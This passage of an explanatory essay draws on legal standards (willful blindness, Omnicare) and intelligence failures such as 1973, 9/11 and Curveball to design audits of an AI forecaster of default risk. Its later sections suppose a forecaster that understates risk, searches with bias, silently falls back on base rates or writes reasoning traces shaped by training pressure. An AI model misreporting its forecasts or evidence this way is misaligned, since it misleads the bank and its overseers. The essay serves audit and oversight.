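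The Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely knows of a serious risk, or who should have known the fact, doesn't meet this standard. It is therefore narrower than the auditors' test, under which an estimate may be a misstatement because of information that managers could reasonably have obtained.

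Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued the company over payments from drug makers. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. An investor would assume, for example, that a company had made some meaningful inquiry before giving an opinion on a legal question, so even a sincere opinion could mislead if the company had never consulted a lawyer or knew that the government took the opposite view.

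In *Omnicare*, the Court said a speaker doesn't have to mention every fact that points the other way, because reasonable people expect opinions to rest on a mixture of evidence. An omission is misleading only if the omitted facts conflict with what a reasonable listener would assume about how the speaker reached the opinion. The law that applied in that case covers documents that companies file when they sell securities, and it doesn't require investors to prove intent.

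### Which methods work on an AI forecaster

The retrospective review works better on AI than on people. An auditor has to use minutes and memories to reconstruct what managers knew, but a bank can read the AI's saved prompt. The bank can also apply the efficiency and cost tests to thousands of forecasts, while Elliott and colleagues had only a few dozen from most people. If the developer updates the model, the bank needs to test each version separately, because opposite biases in two versions could cancel out.

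The cost ratio means something different for a language model. A manager may avoid forecasting high losses to protect a bonus, and an auditor can find that bonus in the manager's contract. A language model may avoid forecasting high defaults because the people who rated its answers during training disliked alarming ones, and in that case the ratio measures a habit rather than a motive.

The comparison of private with public statements carries over best to AI systems made of several models, where messages between research agents and the forecaster correspond to the analysts' emails. If a research agent wrote that the supplier would probably fail but the final forecast was 4%, the bank can examine the step where the warning was dropped. A reasoning trace can serve the same purpose, unless training has put pressure on what the model writes there.

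The rule in *Omnicare* also transfers well to AI forecasts because it depends on what a statement leads its audience to assume. A bank that receives a 4% forecast will assume that the system weighed the documents in its file. If the system ignored the file and reported the base rate, the number was misleading, whether or not anything in the system intended that. The bank's contract can require a statement with each forecast that lists which documents the model used, whether it defaulted to a base rate, and the strongest evidence against the forecast. The bank should check a sample of these statements by removing documents and rerunning the prompt.

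Intent to deceive and wilful blindness are harder to apply. A search log may show that an agent saw an alarming headline and didn't open the article, but some models open very few articles. The bank could compare how often the agent opens alarming and reassuring reports about the same companies. If it opened 5% of the alarming reports and 30% of the reassuring ones, its search would be biased, but that wouldn't show that it expected bad news and avoided it on purpose.

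Both tests apply easily to the people who build and use the system. A vendor may strongly suspect that its forecasting system understates default risk and cancel the checks that would confirm it. Its emails, sales targets and the dates when it postponed a better model are the kinds of evidence that investigators used against the analysts and S&P.

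## How intelligence inquiries treat missed warnings

After a surprise attack, investigators usually find warnings in the files of the service that failed to predict it. They then have to work out whether the people responsible never received the warnings, misread them or withheld them.

### Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 killed more than 2,400 people. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter reconstructed what American officials knew beforehand. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes her description of "a mass and variety of signals" before the attack.

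According to Stanford University Press's summary of *Pearl Harbor*, several agencies each held some of the relevant information, but nobody at the centre put it together. Some of it got lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it.

Some people still suspect that President Roosevelt withheld a warning from the commanders in Hawaii. Slackman (1981) took up that question in a study for the National Park Service because visitors to the memorial kept asking it. Most historians reject the idea. Wohlstetter's account explains the surprise without assuming that Roosevelt withheld anything, though it doesn't disprove that he did. A warning that looks unmistakable in a file compiled after the attack may have looked ambiguous when it arrived among hundreds of other messages.

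### Why the outcome distorts the judgement

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) measured how much being told an outcome changes people's view of the evidence. Students read a description of about 150words, for example of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group was told nothing about the result. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, so three of these groups had false information.

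The students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and those who believed that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

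Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. One sentence in the description said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students who did not know the outcome.

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, their probabilities were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known it, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. An investigator who decides that someone "must have known" is doing something very close to the second task.

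Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. Many other experiments have found hindsight bias, so it is fairly well established, but its size in any one case is uncertain. If it doubled the odds, a reviewer who would have put the supplier's risk at 15% would put it at 26% after learning of the default.

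The bank therefore needs reviewers who don't know what happened to the supplier. It can also use Fischhoff's design and tell one group that the supplier defaulted, another that it survived and a third nothing. Each group marks the documents it considers important. If only the first group picks out the registry filing and the lost contract, those documents stand out mainly because that group knows about the default.

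### What Israeli intelligence held in 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. The Israeli government set up a commission under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. According to CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), the commission held 156 sessions, heard 90 witnesses and took written testimony from 188 more people.

The commission concluded that the leaders of military intelligence had plenty of information but explained it away, and that they failed mainly to connect facts. They held to a theory, later known as the "conception", that Egypt would not attack until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. But President Sadat of Egypt had decided in 1972 on a limited war that didn't require such strikes.

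Israel had many facts to connect. Egypt and Syria had massed unusually large forces at its borders. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) reports that foreign intelligence sources gave Israel 11 warnings of war in September, before King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in person.

The same article explains why few people challenged Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war, but Zeira predicted that there would be no war. He was right, and neither man readily contradicted him afterwards. But Sadat had intended to attack, and postponed the attack only because Syria wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. A bank could come to trust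 its forecasting system too much in the same way, if the system rated a supplier as safe and the supplier survived only because of a last-minute rescue.

### Messages and listening devices

Evidence that emerged over the following decades suggests that military intelligence also held information back. Gross writes in *Declassified* that at 4:45 p.m. on 5 October, about 21 hours before the attack, military intelligence received an urgent message that Syria was expelling its Soviet advisers because it and Egypt intended to go to war. Military intelligence did not send the government a report based on the message until 6:35 the next morning.

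An officer recalled his shift leader saying that Zeira, the head of intelligence, had ordered the message delayed. Zeira replied that he didn't remember giving such an order. He suggested that the message had seemed to add nothing to the existing assessment, and that he may have been hoping for better messages. The officer's account was second-hand, so it doesn't prove who delayed the message.

People can also withhold information without wanting to mislead anyone. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, told the commission that Meir had not received some important information before the war. According to Israel National News, he said officials were still debating whether they were seeing a war or an exercise, and didn't want to give her an incomplete report.

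The longest dispute concerns secret listening devices that Israel had planted in Egypt. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* describes them as battery-powered and attached to telephone and cable lines. Israel's leaders considered them a safeguard that would give at least 48 hours' warning. After Egypt apparently discovered some Israeli equipment in the summer of 1973, only Zeira could authorise the use of the listening devices.

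Menachem Digli, who was in charge of collecting intelligence, testified that in the week before the war he asked Zeira two or three times a day to switch on the special devices. Zeira refused. On the morning of 5 October, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was any unusual chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet." Dayan later told the commission that he was certain the devices were on. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports that this was largely why Dayan believed Egypt couldn't prepare a war unnoticed. Elazar also testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off.

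Silence from a device is evidence only if the device is working. Suppose Dayan had put the chance of war at 30%, and working devices had an 80% chance of detecting preparations and never gave false alarms. Hearing nothing from working devices would lower the chance of war to about 8%. With the devices off, it should have stayed at 30%. An AI forecaster can mislead a bank in the same way by treating an empty result from a failed search tool as an absence of bad news.

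### Zeira's reply, and what remains open

Zeira told the commission that using the devices risked exposing them, so he would use them only if he was uncertain. For most of that week, he had no doubt that Egypt was holding an exercise. He hadn't consulted Elazar because he didn't usually pass responsibility upwards. He said his answer to Dayan's question had not referred to the devices. The published testimony leaves out part of his explanation.

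Forty years later, Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the devices' operator showing that they had been on from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday and had picked up nothing significant. Yossi Langotsky, who had commanded the unit responsible for the devices, said this was only a technical check. The historian Yigal Kipnis sided with Zeira, citing a telegram in which the operator listed the lines he had monitored and the little he had heard.

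Some of the facts are settled. Zeira admitted that he had refused Digli's requests and had not told Elazar. His own document covers only one night and the following morning. His superiors were relying on a source that was off for most of the week.

It is less clear whether he lied to them. Two officers recalled Elazar saying that he had asked Zeira whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. If Zeira did say that, he made a false statement rather than just failing to correct a misunderstanding, but this evidence is also second-hand.

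Zeira's motive is even harder to establish. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph told Israel Hayom that Zeira knew what his superiors believed and chose not to correct them. But the abstract of Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) uses the milder term "communication breakdown", and Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) quotes him as calling Zeira's reasons "a mystery". Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, agrees that Zeira misled his superiors but argues that Dayan probably knew the devices were off, and that Zeira was serving Dayan's policy of letting Egypt and Syria attack first. Raz's argument contradicts Dayan's testimony and relies heavily on inferring what Dayan knew from what he wanted.

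The "conception" and deliberate withholding are compatible explanations. A man who is sure there will be no war has little reason to risk a valuable source or rush an alarming message to the government. But his certainty doesn't explain why he let Dayan go on believing the devices were working.

Nobody knows whether the devices would have given a useful warning. Kipnis says that Egypt sent its final orders by hand, in paper envelopes, so they would not have passed through the monitored lines. One former intelligence officer remembers that the devices picked up confirmation of the preparations for war once they were fully on, just before the attack. Zeira testified that the devices gave no indication of war until it began.

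### The attacks of 2001 and 2023

The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, found that several American agencies each had part of the evidence and that no one connected it in time. This differed from 1973, when one service had most of the evidence and a theory that explained it away. The CIA learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but neither man was on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that extremists might be training at American flight schools. In August, officers in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had aroused suspicion.

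Some officials also withheld information from criminal investigators because they misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence, not because they meant to deceive anyone. The commission acknowledged that it was writing with hindsight and quoted Wohlstetter on how clear a signal becomes after the event.

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, combined both problems. Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan and named it "Jericho Wall". Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, learned of an invasion plan as early as 2018 but didn't consider it a realistic threat. According to Ynet, a senior officer ordered preparations based on "Jericho Wall" at a General Staff meeting in July 2022, but none followed. He had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only by disguising the attack as a drill, or if it mistook its own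 heightened readiness for an Israeli threat.

According to JNS, the army also found in early 2025 that Herzi Halevi, its chief of staff at the time of the attack, heard of the plan only two weeks into the war. So the army had the plan and the officers who studied it didn't act on it, but its commander said he had not been told before then. Asking only whether "the army" knew would miss this difference between the officers and their commander.

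In November 2025, a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It found that the army had enough good intelligence to raise the alarm. Israel National News lists the panel's six main causes, which include a mistaken view of Hamas and a failure to deal with "Jericho Wall", but not deliberate concealment. The panel wasn't fully independent, because its members were former senior officers.

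The panel also criticised how the army had investigated itself. All Israel News reports that nobody had systematically tracked how the plan was handled from August 2022 until the attack, which left a "black hole" in the inquiries. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* describes a further investigation to fill that gap. By then the chief of staff had begun to act on the findings. *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'* (Connor, 2025) reports that he dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others.

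### How investigators test an account

Investigators usually begin with a timeline of when each message arrived, who read it and when they passed it on. They then interview witnesses separately, before the witnesses can align their stories. The order of the questions also matters. A member of the Agranat Commission asked one minister whether he had been certain that the listening devices were on, and told him that they had been off only after he could no longer claim to have had doubts.

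The commission heard Zeira five times. According to Ynet's *Eli Zeira, IDF intelligence chief widely blamed for Yom Kippur War failure*, he gave his own account in the first four hearings. In the fifth, the members confronted him with testimony from senior officials that contradicted his account. Near the end, he acknowledged that he had seen a report that war would break out on 6 October.

Comparing drafts with final reports can show where doubts were dropped. In 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee compared the classified October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons with the public version. The public version left out some of the agencies' disagreements and many phrases such as "we judge", which made its conclusions sound more certain.

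The secret estimate was itself badly wrong. The *Case Study* of Iraq in the WMD Commission's 2005 report recounts that the estimate concluded Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that this conclusion rested almost entirely on one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. Some CIA officers had doubts about him, but nobody passed them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the story in a speech to the United Nations.

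The Curveball case was a false alarm rather than a missed warning, but it raises the same question of who knew what. The commission on WMD intelligence found that the American military service that distributed Curveball's reports had not tried to validate them (OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, 2005). The commission's own method had a gap, since it interviewed neither Curveball nor the German officials who handled him. Those officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had made clear they couldn't verify his claims (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*).

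Validating a source involves asking how it could know what it reports, what it might gain by lying and whether anyone else has confirmed the report. Many reports from one source still count as one source. Suppose a bank's forecaster puts a supplier's risk of default at 4% and then finds four articles, each of which alone would triple the odds. If the articles are independent, the risk rises to 77%. If all four repeat the same press release, it rises only to 11%.

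Analysts also use structured checks to guard against deception. One is a checklist for assessing whether an opponent has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, and whether it has done so before. Another is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts using this method compare each piece of evidence with every plausible explanation. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well does not help analysts choose between them.

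| Evidence in early October 1973 | If Egypt was holding an exercise | If Egypt was about to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Large forces at the Suez Canal | Expected | Expected |
| Soviet families suddenly leaving | Hard to explain | Expected |
| No warning from the listening devices | Expected | Surprising only if the devices were on |

The debate was mostly about the troops, but the evidence about them couldn't settle it. The evacuation of Soviet families was much better evidence. Zeira himself called it the most problematic development, but he still predicted that there would be no attack.

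### Stating sources and confidence

The failures over 9/11 and Iraq led Congress to demand clearer standards for American intelligence reports. The resulting directive, ODNI's *ICD 203*, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including the sources' access and motives, the age of the information and possible deception. If a similar rule had applied in Israel in 1973, Zeira would have had to tell Dayan whether his assessment drew on the listening devices.

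ODNI's directive also requires analysts to state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, which readers easily confuse. It ties "almost no chance" to probabilities of 1 to 5% and "very unlikely" to 5 to 20%, so forecasts of 4% and 15% belong in different categories. But a forecast of 4% on its own doesn't show how confident the analyst is.

According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined levels of confidence, so agencies have used the term inconsistently. A bank could give confidence a testable meaning, such as how far the system's forecasts typically move when one more relevant document arrives. The bank should also require the system to list failed searches and pages it couldn't open.

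### What carries over to AI

Most of these methods have a counterpart for an AI forecaster.

| Method | Counterpart for an AI system | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of messages | Saved prompts and search logs | They show what the model received, not what it concluded |
| Separate interviews | Fresh sessions with copies of the model | The copies aren't independent witnesses |
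| Confronting a witness | Showing a copy the evidence against its answer | A model may agree with a false accusation |
| Comparing drafts with the final report | Comparing research write-ups with the forecast | The model may never have put its conclusion into words |
| Validating sources | Tracing each fact in the prompt to its origin | The bank usually can't trace facts learned in training |
| Checks for deception | Comparing the evidence with each explanation of the miss | A second model that does this may share the first one's blind spots |

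The bank can put the same AI model back in the same situation, which is a great advantage over questioning human witnesses, whose memories change once they learn the outcome. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Afterwards, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A saved copy of the model has no information about the supplier's default, provided the bank keeps the news out of its prompt and search results.

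The bank can also rerun its model with the documents that a failed search would have found, as far as it can reconstruct them, to see what the model would have predicted. Historians of 1973 can't do this with Zeira, so they will never know what he would have predicted if the devices had been on all week.

The great disadvantage in investigating a model is that it has no colleagues to question. Much of the case against Zeira came from people such as Digli, who had argued with him that week and had their own memories and motives. Ten copies of a model that give the same account are more like one witness repeating a statement ten times. Even the research agents in a larger system may all run on the same model and share its habits.

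A bank can partly make up for this by also giving every supplier's file to a model from another developer and storing that model's forecast and reasons with the date. If a supplier later defaults, the bank has a second opinion formed before the default.
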